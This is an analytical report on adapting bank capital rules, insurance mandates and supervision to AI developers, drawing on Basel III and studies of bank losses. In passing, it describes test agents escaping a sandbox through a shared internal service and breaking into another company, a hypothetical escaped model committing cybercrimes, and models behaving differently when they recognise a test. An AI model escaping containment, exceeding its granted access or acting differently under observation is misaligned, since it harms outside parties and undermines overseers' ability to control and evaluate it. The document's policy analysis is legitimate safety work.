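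A new developer would have no loss record to improve. Banks with less than five years of good loss data hold the BIC alone, which here means €2.97 billion however careful the company is. The supervisor may use a shorter record if it would push the multiplier above 1, so a short record can only raise the requirement. National supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Australia as leaving loss history out of the calculation and Canada as including it. Where a supervisor leaves it out, the capital requirement depends only on the firm's size, much like the original requirement of 15 percent of gross income.

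Size, measured by income, is a poor guide to danger at an AI developer. A charge based on average income over three years would lag behind a fast-growing company. If its income was €5 billion, €15 billion and €40 billion, the average is €20 billion, half the latest figure. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only for its own research would earn hardly any income from it, and so would face hardly any charge for it. An internal test, like the one behind the Hugging Face breach, also brings in no income.

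### Harm that other people pay for

The loss component includes only the firm's own costs, so harm to outsiders enters the formula only if the firm has to pay for it.

Suppose that agents from the developer with €100 million of recorded losses a year cause €2 billion of damage at other companies. If the victims can't prove their case and settle for €50 million, the average annual loss rises by €5 million and the capital requirement rises by about €30 million. If a court instead awards them the full €2 billion, the requirement rises by about €900 million, even though the control failure and the damage are the same. A near miss would not raise the requirement.

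The formula therefore strengthens the incentives the liability system already provides, but adds very little where that system is weak. It slightly penalizes a developer that compensates victims voluntarily, because the payment counts as a loss, while a developer that fights in court can wait to record the loss until it has to set money aside for a probable defeat.

A regulator could change this by adding the estimated harm to outsiders to the loss component, regardless of who paid for it. It could also assign a cost to serious near misses. Both changes would make the charge fit AI much better, but a large part of the requirement would then depend on contestable estimates instead of figures from the accounts, which is the problem Basel III was meant to reduce.

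Banks subtract insurance payments from their losses once they have received the money, and they don't count premiums as losses. If the developer loses €400 million a year and an insurer reimburses €300 million of it, the required capital falls from €3.7 billion to about €2.5 billion. Most of the incentive to prevent those losses then has to come from the insurer.

### Reserves and safety buffers for AI

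An informal proposal from 2026 bases the reserve on the kind of model a developer sells rather than on loss history. The reserve is a percentage of the revenue from tokens, the small units of text for which developers bill customers. The percentages are only illustrative, and the last column of the table applies them to token revenue of €20 billion.

| Kind of model | Share of token revenue | Reserve |
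|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with formal proofs covering more than 80 percent of its outputs | 1–3 percent | €0.2–0.6 billion |
| General, after standard tests and attacks by outside testers | 5–10 percent | €1–2 billion |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35 percent or more | €4–7 billion or more |

One clear advantage of this over Basel III is that a developer would save money by making its model easier to check before anything went wrong. Moving from the bottom row to the middle one would free at least €2 billion. Investors would also anticipate the charge and value companies with riskier models less.

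The weak part of this requirement is how it measures risk. Proof coverage is a better measure of whether outputs are correct than of whether they are harmful. A formal proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but that program could be designed to break into a server. Tying the reserve to token revenue would also leave out internal tests and any model that a developer gives away.

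Mehta goes further and replaces the money. The proposal covers the models that developers use internally for research, testing and production, which is where many of the worst known incidents began. Alongside effective compute-at-risk, the product of training compute, autonomy and reach, it uses two other measures. One is cumulative red-team hours, the time that experts have spent attacking a model to find its weaknesses:

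CRTH(*m*) = Σ *h* × *ι* × *α*

For each evaluator, *h* is the number of hours, *ι* is a weight for independence and *α* is a weight for access. Mehta's provisional access weights run from 0.2 for testers who can only send the model questions to 1.0 for testers with access to all its parameters and internal workings. An entirely independent team that spends 1,000 hours sending questions earns a credit of 200 hours. If the developer's own staff have full access and an independence weight of, say, 0.3, their 1,000 hours count as 300. The formula gives developers a reason to give outsiders more access, because full access would raise the independent team's credit from 200 hours to 1,000.

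The other measure, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1. It reflects how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policies and limits its use of tools when testers put it under pressure or give it long tasks. High compute-at-risk, few testing hours or a low robustness score would each increase the "buffer" a model needs. The buffer consists of more testing, more independent audits, tighter network isolation, fewer tools and slower deployment. Unlike a reserve of government bonds, these measures can prevent harm directly, but they can't compensate victims.

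Mehta also adapts two rules that Basel III applies to banks. The most important developers would face stricter requirements based on their overall footprint rather than on any particular model. Requirements for the whole industry would tighten when capabilities were rising unusually fast and relax when progress slowed. A public index, based mainly on how fast the leading developers' combined compute-at-risk was growing, would guide officials' decisions to tighten or relax them. Officials could depart from the index but would have to explain why. Mehta argues that rules that can loosen are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

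This system would have struggled with the Hugging Face breach. The official body running the scheme would update a model's score whenever the model's reach changed, but in July 2026 OpenAI didn't know how far its agents could reach. A score based on the company's understanding of its sandbox would have stayed low even after the agents got onto the internet. Assuming that the sandbox fails when assigning reach would avoid this, but it would also put tight restrictions on every test of a capable model. The robustness score has a similar weakness because, as Mehta acknowledges, some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

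### When compulsory insurance makes a firm safer

An insurer can also charge a firm for its risk in advance. But an insured firm may take less care because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem called moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance can reduce harm despite this problem.

Trout begins with an ideal case in which firms are rational and well informed, and liability makes them pay for all the harm they cause. These firms already take the right amount of care, so insurance can't improve on it. Limited assets, overconfidence, fierce competition and other distortions usually lead real firms to take too little care. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard. Insurers try to increase care by adjusting premiums, inspecting the firm, setting conditions, making it bear part of each loss, or paying for safety research.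 Insurance makes the firm safer overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

The best-known distortion is judgment-proofness. Suppose a developer has assets of €10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €100 billion of harm. It could halve that chance by spending €30 million a year. The precaution would save society an average of €50 million a year (0.0005 × €100 billion), which is more than it costs. But the developer can lose only €10 billion, so its own average saving would be €5 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

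| Arrangement | Developer's average saving from the precaution, per year | Worth €30 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| It could pay for all the harm | €50 million | Yes |
| It has only €10 billion | €5 million | No |
| A fixed requirement raises its assets to €20 billion | €10 million | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects the precaution | €50 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, with a premium that doesn't | €0 | No |

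The last two rows show that the effect of insurance depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can see the precaution and prices it correctly, the developer has the same incentive to take it as a company with unlimited funds. If the insurer can't see it, insurance removes even the small incentive the developer had before.

A fixed asset requirement would have to reach €60 billion to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer. A regulator could achieve the same result with a much smaller requirement by lowering it for developers that take the precaution. At the 6 percent cost used earlier, a reduction of €500 million would save the developer the necessary €30 million a year. But the regulator, like the insurer, would have to be able to tell whether the precaution was in place.

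A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance against harm that it will never pay for, so Trout argues that the government has to make it compulsory. The research Trout cites on environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies, finds strong evidence that limited liability makes firms less careful and that compulsory insurance can help. In theory, though, a nearly insolvent firm may spend more on safety than expected, because the money might otherwise have gone to its victims, which in effect makes safety cheaper for the firm. This effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it offers little protection against rare catastrophes.

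Theory doesn't settle whether a minimum asset requirement or insurance would work better for an AI developer. According to Trout, asset requirements may work better when a firm mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance may work better when it mainly controls the accident's size. A developer controls both. Checking a test environment's network settings makes an agent less likely to escape, while an automatic shutdown limits what an escaped agent can do.

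Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for large, rare accidents that harm people who aren't customers. Unlike customers, these people can't put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to this the following year, although nobody has reported that they copied themselves to Hugging Face's servers. Insurance against accidents would do little about customers who deliberately use a model to cause harm, since they can't buy cover for their crimes.

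Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would require a few large developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would do this through one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. The law would prohibit a developer from using a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns alone, because the risk would stay with the developer. A single insurer wouldn't have to cut its prices to compete, and it could pay for safety research that benefits every member. Car insurers have done something similar by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

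A mutual would also give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' mistakes. After one member's agents broke into an outside company, the rest would want to know why before they renewed its cover. But the members would be rivals with secrets to protect, and a shared contractor or software flaw could produce claims from several of them at once. If their combined assets were €60 billion, they could not fully compensate the victims of a €100 billion catastrophe unless the mutual had passed part of the risk to outside insurers or the government. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a market in AI insurance, though Trout says the company did not fund the research. The paper also notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win customers, encouraged box-ticking, or helped clients hide information.

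### Objections and replies

A catastrophe could cause losses far larger than any capital buffer. The invented developer's requirement of €3.7 billion would cover less than 4 percent of a €100 billion disaster. Supporters can reply that most failures are smaller, and that the requirement is meant to prevent accidents as well as pay for them. That reply works if the requirement falls when a developer takes precautions, but it works less well for Basel III, which lowers the requirement for a developer that has been lucky so far, however dangerous its next model is.

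When banks' buffers run out, a central bank can also lend to the whole financial system. Mehta notes that nothing equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread, and concludes that the safeguards in place beforehand matter even more. A government might still compensate victims. If developers expect that, they have less reason to prevent the largest disasters, a problem Trout calls charity hazard.

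Another objection is that developers would learn to improve their numbers without reducing their risk. According to Mehta, banks did this by choosing favorable assumptions in their internal models. Basel III added a floor, so a bank's own models can't bring its total risk figure below 72.5 percent of the standard method's result. Mehta proposes something similar for AI. Evaluators would score autonomy and reach using standard tables, developers would publish both the standard score and their own, and outside auditors could check the scoring and trigger penalties for serious misreporting. Fewer testing hours would mean a larger buffer, so a developer couldn't gain by skipping tests.

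These remedies would catch a developer that reports a suspiciously low score. They wouldn't help much if the standard tables are wrong, and nobody has the data to check the tables. Loss figures are harder to invent than scores, but a capital charge based on them would give developers a reason not to look for failures. A regulator would need to penalize concealment more heavily than the losses.

The cost might fall hardest on small companies. Large developers can afford lawyers, auditors and idle reserves, and may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Mehta would reduce this problem by scaling requirements to capability and footprint, which seems right for most startups. Scaling wouldn't help a small company that built a frontier model, and such a company is the most likely to lack the money to pay damages it owes.

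Finally, money doesn't repair irreversible harm. A developer can't buy back stolen model weights once copies are circulating, and compensation does nothing for people who have died. A charge can still deter such harm if someone sets it high enough in advance. But if a catastrophe destroyed the company, and perhaps the courts and insurers too, nobody could enforce a later payment, so only charges paid beforehand could act as a deterrent. Limits on access, tools and deployment make more sense for catastrophes of that kind, which is the best argument for Mehta's version of a buffer.

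Mehta takes seriously the possibility that this system would create false confidence, with ratios and tiers that look rigorous but rest on estimates of estimates. Mehta proposes trying it first in exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider or a compromised supplier, and measuring how quickly people respond and how long the intrusion lasts. These exercises could expose a useless metric fairly quickly, but they would be much less helpful for judging whether a robustness score of, say, 0.9 is high enough for a model that can break into other companies.

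## Do capital requirements reduce operational losses?

The most direct evidence comes from comparing European banks, which had to hold capital for operational risk from 2007, with American banks, most of which did not. *Operational Risk Capital* (Conlon, Huan and Ongena, 2020) made this comparison and estimated that the requirement cut losses by up to 90 percent. That figure is probably too high, and the details suggest the capital itself wasn't the main cause of the reduction.

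### European and American banks compared

The study covers 69 European and 67 American banks between 2000 and 2015. Its main sample has 710 bank-years, counting only years in which a bank had at least one reported loss. The losses come from SAS OpRisk Global Data, a commercial database of losses above $100,000 compiled from news reports, court records and securities filings. Conlon and colleagues left out the large American banks that also had to adopt Basel II, and any bank that didn't survive the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

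The European banks were larger on average and earned more of their income from sources other than interest. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers weighted the American banks so that, as a group, they matched the European ones in 2006 on size, profitability and type of income. They then estimated an equation of this form:

ln(loss) = bank effect + year effect + β × (European bank, 2007 or later) + other characteristics

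The bank effect controls for permanent differences between banks, and the year effect controls for changes that affected all banks at once. β measures how much more losses changed at European banks than at American ones. The main estimate is −2.40, which, because the equation uses logarithms, means that European losses were e^−2.40, or about 9 percent, of what they would have been if they had followed the American trend. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 98 percent lower losses.

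The table converts the estimates for different groups of banks and losses in the same way.

| Group | β | Implied change in losses | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All European banks | −2.40 | 91 percent lower | Yes |
| Banks using their own models (advanced approach) | −2.01 | 87 percent lower | Yes |
| Banks using the standardised approach | −2.08 | 87 percent lower | Yes |
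| Banks using the basic indicator approach | −0.86 | 58 percent lower | No |
| Banks with more capital before the rule | −2.00 | 86 percent lower | Yes |
| Banks with less capital before the rule | −0.87 | 58 percent lower | No |
| Few shares held by institutional investors | −2.38 | 91 percent lower | Yes |
| Many shares held by institutional investors | −1.99 | 86 percent lower | No |
| Losses with internal causes | −3.58 | 97 percent lower | Yes |
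| Losses with external causes | −0.73 | 52 percent lower | No |

The rule may have had an effect in some of the groups marked "no", although Conlon and colleagues conclude that it had none. The estimates for banks with many and few institutional investors are almost the same, but the estimate for banks with many is less precise. The gap between internal and external losses is more convincing, because a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The gap between the basic approach and the other two could be due to chance in this sample, but it is much clearer in a larger sample that counts years without a reported loss as having zero losses.

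The result for banks with less capital would be important if it held up. The proposed explanation is that a bank under pressure to find capital saves money by putting off system upgrades and risk management, and later suffers outages and fines. An AI developer that spends all its spare money on computing power is in a similar position, so a capital rule might help least at the companies most tempted to cut corners. But "less capital" only means that a bank was in the lower half of the sample, so many of these banks may not have been under much pressure.

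The study doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. A later version has a new title, and co-author Huan's 2025 CV still lists it as a working paper.

### Could the financial crisis explain the result?

The rule took effect in the same year that the crisis began in the American mortgage market. One version of the equation estimates the changes in America and Europe separately. After allowing for size and other characteristics, typical losses rose almost fivefold at the matched American banks after 2007 and fell by about half at the European banks. Most of the estimated 90 percent reduction therefore comes from the American increase. If European losses would have stayed flat without the rule, it cut them by about 50 percent, which would still be a large effect for a regulation of this kind.

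Conlon and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of the financial crisis in several ways. The estimated reduction was 88 percent when they dropped losses from events that began in 2007–2009, and 96 percent when they dropped losses that banks booked in those years. Neither check would exclude the loss of a bank that mis-sold mortgages in 2005 and settled in 2012. This is the most obvious problem, because Aldasoro and colleagues found that the jump in losses after the crisis came largely from improper practices at large banks before it, which the banks recognized only later. Two other checks by Conlon and colleagues are more relevant. The estimate hardly changed when they subtracted legal liabilities from the losses, or when they allowed for each bank's exposure to mortgages. Leaving out the largest American banks also removes some of the biggest mortgage settlements.

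The timing is harder to explain. The estimated reduction is already 82 percent in a narrow window from 2006 to 2008. The study dates each loss by when the bank booked it, and banks in Aldasoro and colleagues' data took more than a year on average to discover and book a loss. Many of the losses booked in 2007 and 2008 must therefore have come from events before the rule applied. Banks had known for several years that the rule was coming and could have improved their controls early, but then losses would probably have started falling before 2007.

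There is no clear sign that European banks' losses were already falling relative to American banks' before the rule, but the data from those years are too thin to show much. Only 163 of the 710 bank-years fall before 2007, and only nine are from 2000. In individual years before the rule, the gap between European and American losses ranges from about a quarter of its 2007 level to more than four times that level. None of these differences is statistically significant, which the researchers take as evidence that the two groups were on parallel paths. But with so few observations, they could have missed a fairly steep difference in trend. They also tested 2004 and 2012 as false start dates for the rule and found no reduction in either case. In one version of the 2004 test, European losses had been rising significantly faster than American ones, so part of the later fall may have been a return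 to normal.

Public loss data are also incomplete, because they include only losses that reached a newspaper, a court or a regulator's filing. The whole SAS database holds about 35,000 events, fewer than half of them in finance, while American supervisors' confidential records contain about 300,000 losses above $20,000 at 38 banking groups. This would bias the result if the difference in openness between Europe and the United States changed over time, though not if it stayed constant. For example, if American prosecutors and journalists paid more attention to banks after the crisis, more American losses would have become public even if the true number had stayed the same. Controlling for how often the *Financial Times* mentioned each bank made little difference, but mentions in a British newspaper are a crude measure of scrutiny by American authorities.

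### What did the work?

The Basel Committee expected Basel II to reduce the total capital requirement for European banks, because lower charges for credit risk would outweigh the new charge for operational risk. So the effect on losses is unlikely to have come from shareholders having more money at stake. The rule did make the capital cost of operational risk visible, and it came with new duties.

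The estimated reduction in losses is 87 percent both for banks using the advanced approach and for those using the standardised approach. If the incentive to lower the capital charge had caused the reduction, it should have been larger at banks using the advanced approach, because only they could lower their charge by lowering their expected losses.

Banks in both groups had to satisfy their supervisors about their governance and risk management before they could use either method. Banks using the basic approach faced no such test and showed no clear reduction in losses. The split between internal and external losses is also consistent with governance playing a role, since better governance should prevent more rogue trading than burglary. In *Basel II and Operational Risk*, the later version of the study, Ongena, Conlon and Huan (2020) put more weight on this point and conclude that capital,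 supervision and disclosure work best together.

 

This is not settled, because banks chose their own method. Well-run banks were more likely to want the demanding methods and to get permission to use them, so the entry test may have selected better-run banks without improving any of them. Comparing banks that narrowly passed with banks that narrowly failed would help show whether the duties attached to those methods reduced losses. So would studying a country where supervisors imposed the same duties on banks using the basic approach. If losses didn't fall there, the duties probably didn't cause the lower losses elsewhere.

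Two other facts count somewhat against the governance explanation. Banks using the advanced approach could lower their charge by adjusting the model instead of reducing losses, which would have weakened the charge's incentive to reduce losses and made the two methods look alike. And in a 2014 review, seven years into the new regime, the Basel Committee found that banks had implemented several of its risk management principles poorly. Principles that banks only partly followed are unlikely to have caused a 90 percent reduction, though they could explain a smaller one.

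For AI developers, the closest equivalent of the basic approach would be a flat charge on revenue, but this study gives little reason to expect that it would reduce losses much. A charge with an entry test looks more promising, mainly for failures that begin inside the company, such as faulty releases and badly isolated tests.

### Do past losses predict future ones?

A capital rule can also reward better control directly, by requiring a firm to hold more capital after it has had losses. That is fair only if past losses help predict future risk. Curti and Migueis tested this in *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, using the confidential American records, which cover more than $230 billion of losses between 2000 and 2017.

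A bank's losses over the previous year helped to predict its losses in the next quarter, after allowing for size, profitability, capital and the state of the economy. This was true for all seven Basel event types, and past losses also helped to predict unusually bad quarters. They remained informative for up to three years. The number of past losses was generally a better guide than their average size, probably because one very large loss can distort an average. Losses at other banks also helped to predict a bank's own losses, which is another argument for pooling data.

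Curti and Migueis then compared past losses with two other signs of how well a bank manages its risks: an academic index of the strength of its risk management function, and the number of unresolved operational risk problems that Federal Reserve examiners had told it to fix. Past losses predicted future losses better than either. The researchers think losses reflect things that are hard to measure, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its culture, and they don't claim that one loss causes the next.

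This is weaker evidence against examiners than it sounds. A count of findings gives a missing document the same weight as a broken payment system, and the typical bank had only one finding outstanding. More importantly, when a finding leads a bank to fix a weakness, the fix prevents the loss that the finding would have predicted, so findings predict losses less well when examiners are better at getting problems fixed.

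The results also suggest that Basel III uses loss history crudely. Its formula averages the amount lost over ten years, although losses more than three years old added little information and the number of losses was more informative than their size. A regulator of AI developers could do better by counting recent incidents, including those that cost the developer nothing. The regulator would have to check the count, since a developer could lower it by searching less thoroughly for incidents.

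### Why regulators withdrew banks' own models

Basel III abolished the advanced approach, which was meant to be the most accurate of the three methods. One problem was that reasonable models gave different results. Aldasoro and colleagues calculated that covering extreme operational losses would take 6 to 12 percent of gross income, depending on the statistical method. For a bank with gross income of €20 billion, that is €1.2 billion to €2.4 billion. A bank that can choose its method has a reason to prefer the lower figure, and a supervisor has little data to prove it wrong.

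The models also failed to predict the largest losses. McConnell's *Modeling operational risk capital* reports that large banks have lost more than $200 billion since 2008, mainly through fines, lawsuits and compensation for misconduct. The models treated such losses as particular to each bank, but the largest ones hit many banks for similar reasons. A model fitted to one bank's history could not predict losses from a practice that the whole industry had adopted but regulators had not yet punished. AI developers are exposed to the same kind of error because they share contractors, software and training methods.

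Ames argued in *Bank capital for operational risk* that until people understand operational risk better, capital should depend on simpler, more standardized and more stable methods. Some evidence suggests that the new Basel III formula gives better protection. A European Banking Authority study of 146 banks, reported in *Basel III op risk method a stronger guard against losses*, found that losses exceeded a bank's operational risk capital on ten occasions between 2015 and 2017. Under Basel III, losses would have exceeded capital less often and by smaller amounts. This supports the amount of capital the formula produces, but it doesn't show that the formula distinguishes careful banks from careless ones.

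### Capital that ignores the loss record

Many regulators have gone further and removed loss history as well, by fixing the loss multiplier at 1. The European Union's version took effect in 2025, and banks there can no longer lower their operational risk capital requirements by reducing their losses. According to ORX's *Basel IV finalisation lessons from CRR3's first year in Europe*, operational risk then rose from about 10 to about 13 percent of banks' total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which their capital requirements are based.

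In the United States, the standard capital rules have not covered operational risk. Only the largest banks have had to hold capital against it, calculated with their own models. At the end of 2019, operational risk made up 29 percent of the model-based capital requirements at ten of these banks. American regulators revisited the subject in a new capital proposal in March 2026, and they face the same choice about loss history.

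The arguments for leaving loss history out of the capital charge are mostly practical. A charge based on size is easy to calculate and compare, and hard to manipulate. A bank doesn't have to hold extra capital for years because of losses from a business it has already closed, and it has no reason to delay recording a loss. Critics answer that two banks of the same size will hold the same capital even if one loses ten times as much as the other, so the rule no longer rewards better control. Curti and Migueis's findings support the critics, since they show that regulators would be ignoring useful information.

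If governance duties produced most of the European reduction, though, this argument concerns the less important change. The more important one is that the new formula applies to every bank automatically, with no entry test. Supervisors can still insist on good risk management, but they can no longer make it a condition of approval.

### Capital that a firm can't spend

Required capital is also less useful after an accident than its size suggests, because a firm that spends it falls below the minimum. Suppose the developer with a business indicator of €20 billion and ten years without losses holds exactly the €1.61 billion that Basel III would require. If it loses €1 billion, it has €0.61 billion left. If the formula includes loss history, its requirement rises to €2.47 billion, so it must find another €1.86 billion just after a public failure. If the multiplier is instead fixed at 1, the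 requirement is €2.97 billion both before and after the loss, and the developer only has to replace the €1 billion it lost.

Banks hold more capital than the minimum and use the excess to absorb losses. The minimum mainly protects creditors if the bank has to close. A reserve meant to compensate people harmed by an AI system would need different rules that specify when the developer could pay claims from it and how long the developer would have to refill it. Those rules would also have to allow for a failure that hit several developers at once, since they would all be seeking new money from the same investors.

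## What can a supervisor do that a fixed rule cannot?

A supervisor can demand changes at one firm even if that firm has broken no rule. After 2007, European banks had to satisfy their supervisors as well as hold capital, and supervision may account for more of the fall in losses than the capital does.

### How bank supervision works

American supervisors used to judge a bank about once a year, mainly by checking the quality of its loans on the day of the examination. In the early 1990s they also began to examine how a bank identifies and controls its risks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how supervisors now meet managers frequently, read the bank's internal reports and compare what they find with the rest of the industry.

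Bank supervisors summarize their view of a bank in a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5 (most concern). The best-known ratings, called CAMELS, cover capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the main American bank supervisors, uses an assessment of operational risk in setting these ratings, according to Insurance Journal. The overall rating affects how closely the OCC watches a bank, what business the bank may do and how much capital it needs.

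When bank supervisors find a weakness, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a private written finding that describes the problem and sets a timetable. The bank writes a plan to fix it, and the supervisors approve the plan and check progress against it. If the bank falls behind, supervisors can issue a public enforcement order, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. The threat of these steps gives the bank a reason to take private findings seriously.

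### Following a firm that keeps changing

Supporters of supervision argue that a supervisor's judgment can keep up with a firm that changes faster than a legislature can write rules. The Hugging Face breach is a good example. A plausible rule would have required developers to block outgoing connections from test environments. OpenAI says it already does this by default, so it might well have complied, but its agents got out through a shared internal service. An examiner who could talk to engineers and read their incident records could have asked what else the test environments were connected to.

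An examiner with access to the records of the team that noticed the agents' behavior in late May could have issued a finding on, say, June 3 that gave OpenAI four weeks to separate the tests. If OpenAI had missed that deadline, the examiner would have had grounds to stop all hacking tests when agents took over the shared service on July 4, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That account relies on hindsight. An examiner might have agreed with the on-call staff who let the test continue after the June 27 alert. The examiner would also have had to be there most weeks, because only 46 days passed between May 26 and the start of the break-in. An annual inspection could easily have missed the whole episode.

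Supervisors also see several firms at once. A supervisor who knew about the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests could have asked every other developer to check its own test environments the same day, without naming Anthropic. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may work partly by giving a bank's risk managers more influence over the heads of its business units. Similarly, staff at an AI developer who wanted to stop a test would have support from outside the company.

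### Capture, expertise and secrecy

Supervisors who work closely with a firm may start to see things its way, a problem known as capture. Hirtle and colleagues list a bank's influence over its supervisors as one reason close supervision might not make the bank safer. They also cite research on American banks that switched between national and state charters, and so changed supervisors. These banks typically got a better rating from the new supervisor. AI developers can choose their supervisors less easily, because a state can regulate any company whose models operate there. However, a developer's supervisors may hope to work for it later.

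Judgment also varies from person to person. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, cite evidence that a bank's rating depends partly on which examiner leads the review. They also build on research finding that federal examiners rate the same bank more harshly than state examiners do. This matters for AI because the American laws on frontier developers are state laws.

Hiring people with the right expertise may be the hardest problem. Correia and colleagues cite an estimate that the OCC employs over 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300. New York's new AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An AI supervisor wouldn't need thousands of people, since there are far fewer frontier developers than banks. Ten examiners at each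 of six developers would be 60 people. But they would need to understand how agents get out of test environments, and the developers want to hire the same people.

Supervisors have good reasons to keep their findings confidential. A published bad rating could cause depositors to withdraw their money, and a published finding about a developer's sandbox would help attackers. Firms may also be more candid in private. However, confidentiality prevents outsiders from telling whether supervisors are doing their job. The public doesn't normally see supervisory ratings, but in 2024 people familiar with the matter revealed that the OCC had rated operational risk management "insufficient" or "weak" at 11 of the 22 large banks it supervised, as Insurance Journal reported. The OCC had evidently looked hard enough to find problems, but half of these banks still had weak controls after many years of supervision.

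### When the supervisors left

The clearest test of what supervision adds came in 1983, when the regional authority that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mainly financed homes) in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The move was rushed and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 institutions, or about 250 each. Later in the decade, the norm was no more than three institutions per supervisor. Supervision took about two years to recover.

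*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the federally chartered institutions in this region with similar ones elsewhere. The same federal rules, including capital requirements, applied to both groups throughout. At the institutions that lost their supervisors, risky real estate investments rose by about 7 percentage points as a share of assets. These institutions also grew faster, used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital, and were more likely to fail.

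Texas was about to have a severe property slump, which could have explained the failures. Kandrac and Schlusche looked at commercial banks in the same regional economy, which had a different supervisor, and found no similar pattern. This makes the loss of supervision a convincing cause. The effect may have been unusually large, though, because Congress had only recently allowed these lenders to make riskier investments. AI companies are similarly moving quickly into activities that nobody has much experience of controlling.

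It is harder to say which part of oversight mattered. Examiners checked accounts for technical compliance, while separate supervisors visited lenders, judged their managers and asked for changes. The supervisors left all at once, which suggests that judgment mattered more than compliance checks. But the move also disrupted examinations, and their number didn't recover until 1986. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version, therefore attributes the results to the loss of both supervision and examination.

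### Closer and stricter supervision

Hirtle and colleagues studied a smaller difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, and its examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each. A bank that ranks near the top of its district by size might be middle-sized in another. The researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts, so the main difference was how much attention examiners gave them.

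The top-ranked banks had a 15 to 25 percent lower share of loans in default or close to it, and their earnings were steadier. A 20 percent increase in supervisory hours was associated with 9 to 10 percent less volatile earnings. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and grew about as fast as the others, which counters the common objection that supervision holds firms back. The matching can't rule out some other advantage of being a big bank in a small district, such as weaker competition. The study also doesn't show what the supervisors did to produce the result.

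Correia and colleagues studied confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. Examinations more than doubled in both frequency and length before a bank failed. Supervisors took public enforcement action against more than 80 percent of the banks that later failed, compared with 35 percent of the rest. In the final year before a failure, supervisors generally expected trouble.

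A working paper that has not been peer reviewed estimates the effects of stricter supervision using banks whose examinations rotated between federal and state agencies. Which agency was examining a bank when the 2008 financial crisis began was close to random, and federal examiners were usually stricter. Banks with the stricter supervisor admitted more losses, paid out less in dividends and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4 percent failed. Authorities closed the failing banks about a year sooner, and the closures cost the deposit insurance fund less. Stricter supervision also reduced lending during the crisis.

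Stricter supervision led to more bank failures because a lenient supervisor would have let some banks that were already in trouble carry on. A strict supervisor of AI developers could likewise increase the number of reported incidents and halted tests in its first years.

These studies also show how much a capital requirement depends on supervision. Without supervisors, savings and loan associations overstated their capital. In Correia and colleagues' data, corrections that banks made to their accounts after examinations explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital in the five years before they failed. A developer's losses and risks would be harder to check than a bank's loans.

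### Does supervision reduce operational losses?

The studies described so far measure risky lending, swings in earnings and bank closures, but none measures operational failures directly. Operational losses affect earnings, but the studies don't separate them from losses from bad loans. A supervisor who is good at spotting a weak property loan may be much worse at spotting a weak access control.

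Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks' operational losses are lower where supervision is stronger. They compared world regions over time, scoring each region's supervision from 0 to 1. A region scores higher if its countries' supervisors are independent of the government, examine banks effectively and cover every institution. When a region's score rose by 0.1, operational losses relative to banks' income were about 41 percent lower the following year. (The working paper's text says 67 percent, but its estimate of −5.2 on a logarithmic scale implies 41.) Banks also had fewer losses, though the average size of a loss didn't clearly change. Losses from hacking and technology failures fell at least as much as losses overall.

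This is the most relevant result for AI developers and also one of the weakest. It rests on about 130 yearly observations of whole regions, and the 41 percent estimate has an uncertainty range of about 3 to 64 percent. The index changes slowly, so anything else that gradually improved in the same regions could explain the result. One of the index's four questions is whether a country had adopted the latest Basel capital standard, so the index can't separate supervision from capital rules. Stronger supervision also went with faster discovery, but that is unlikely to explain the fall because faster discovery would tend to increase recorded losses in the short run.

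### Randomly assigned inspections

Workplace safety has better evidence because a regulator used a lottery to choose some of the firms it inspected. Inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, so the firms they visit may have more accidents than other firms even if inspections help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparisons without random assignment can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

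Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 similar, eligible ones it had not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival. The lower compensation costs make it less likely that injury counts fell only because employers recorded fewer injuries.

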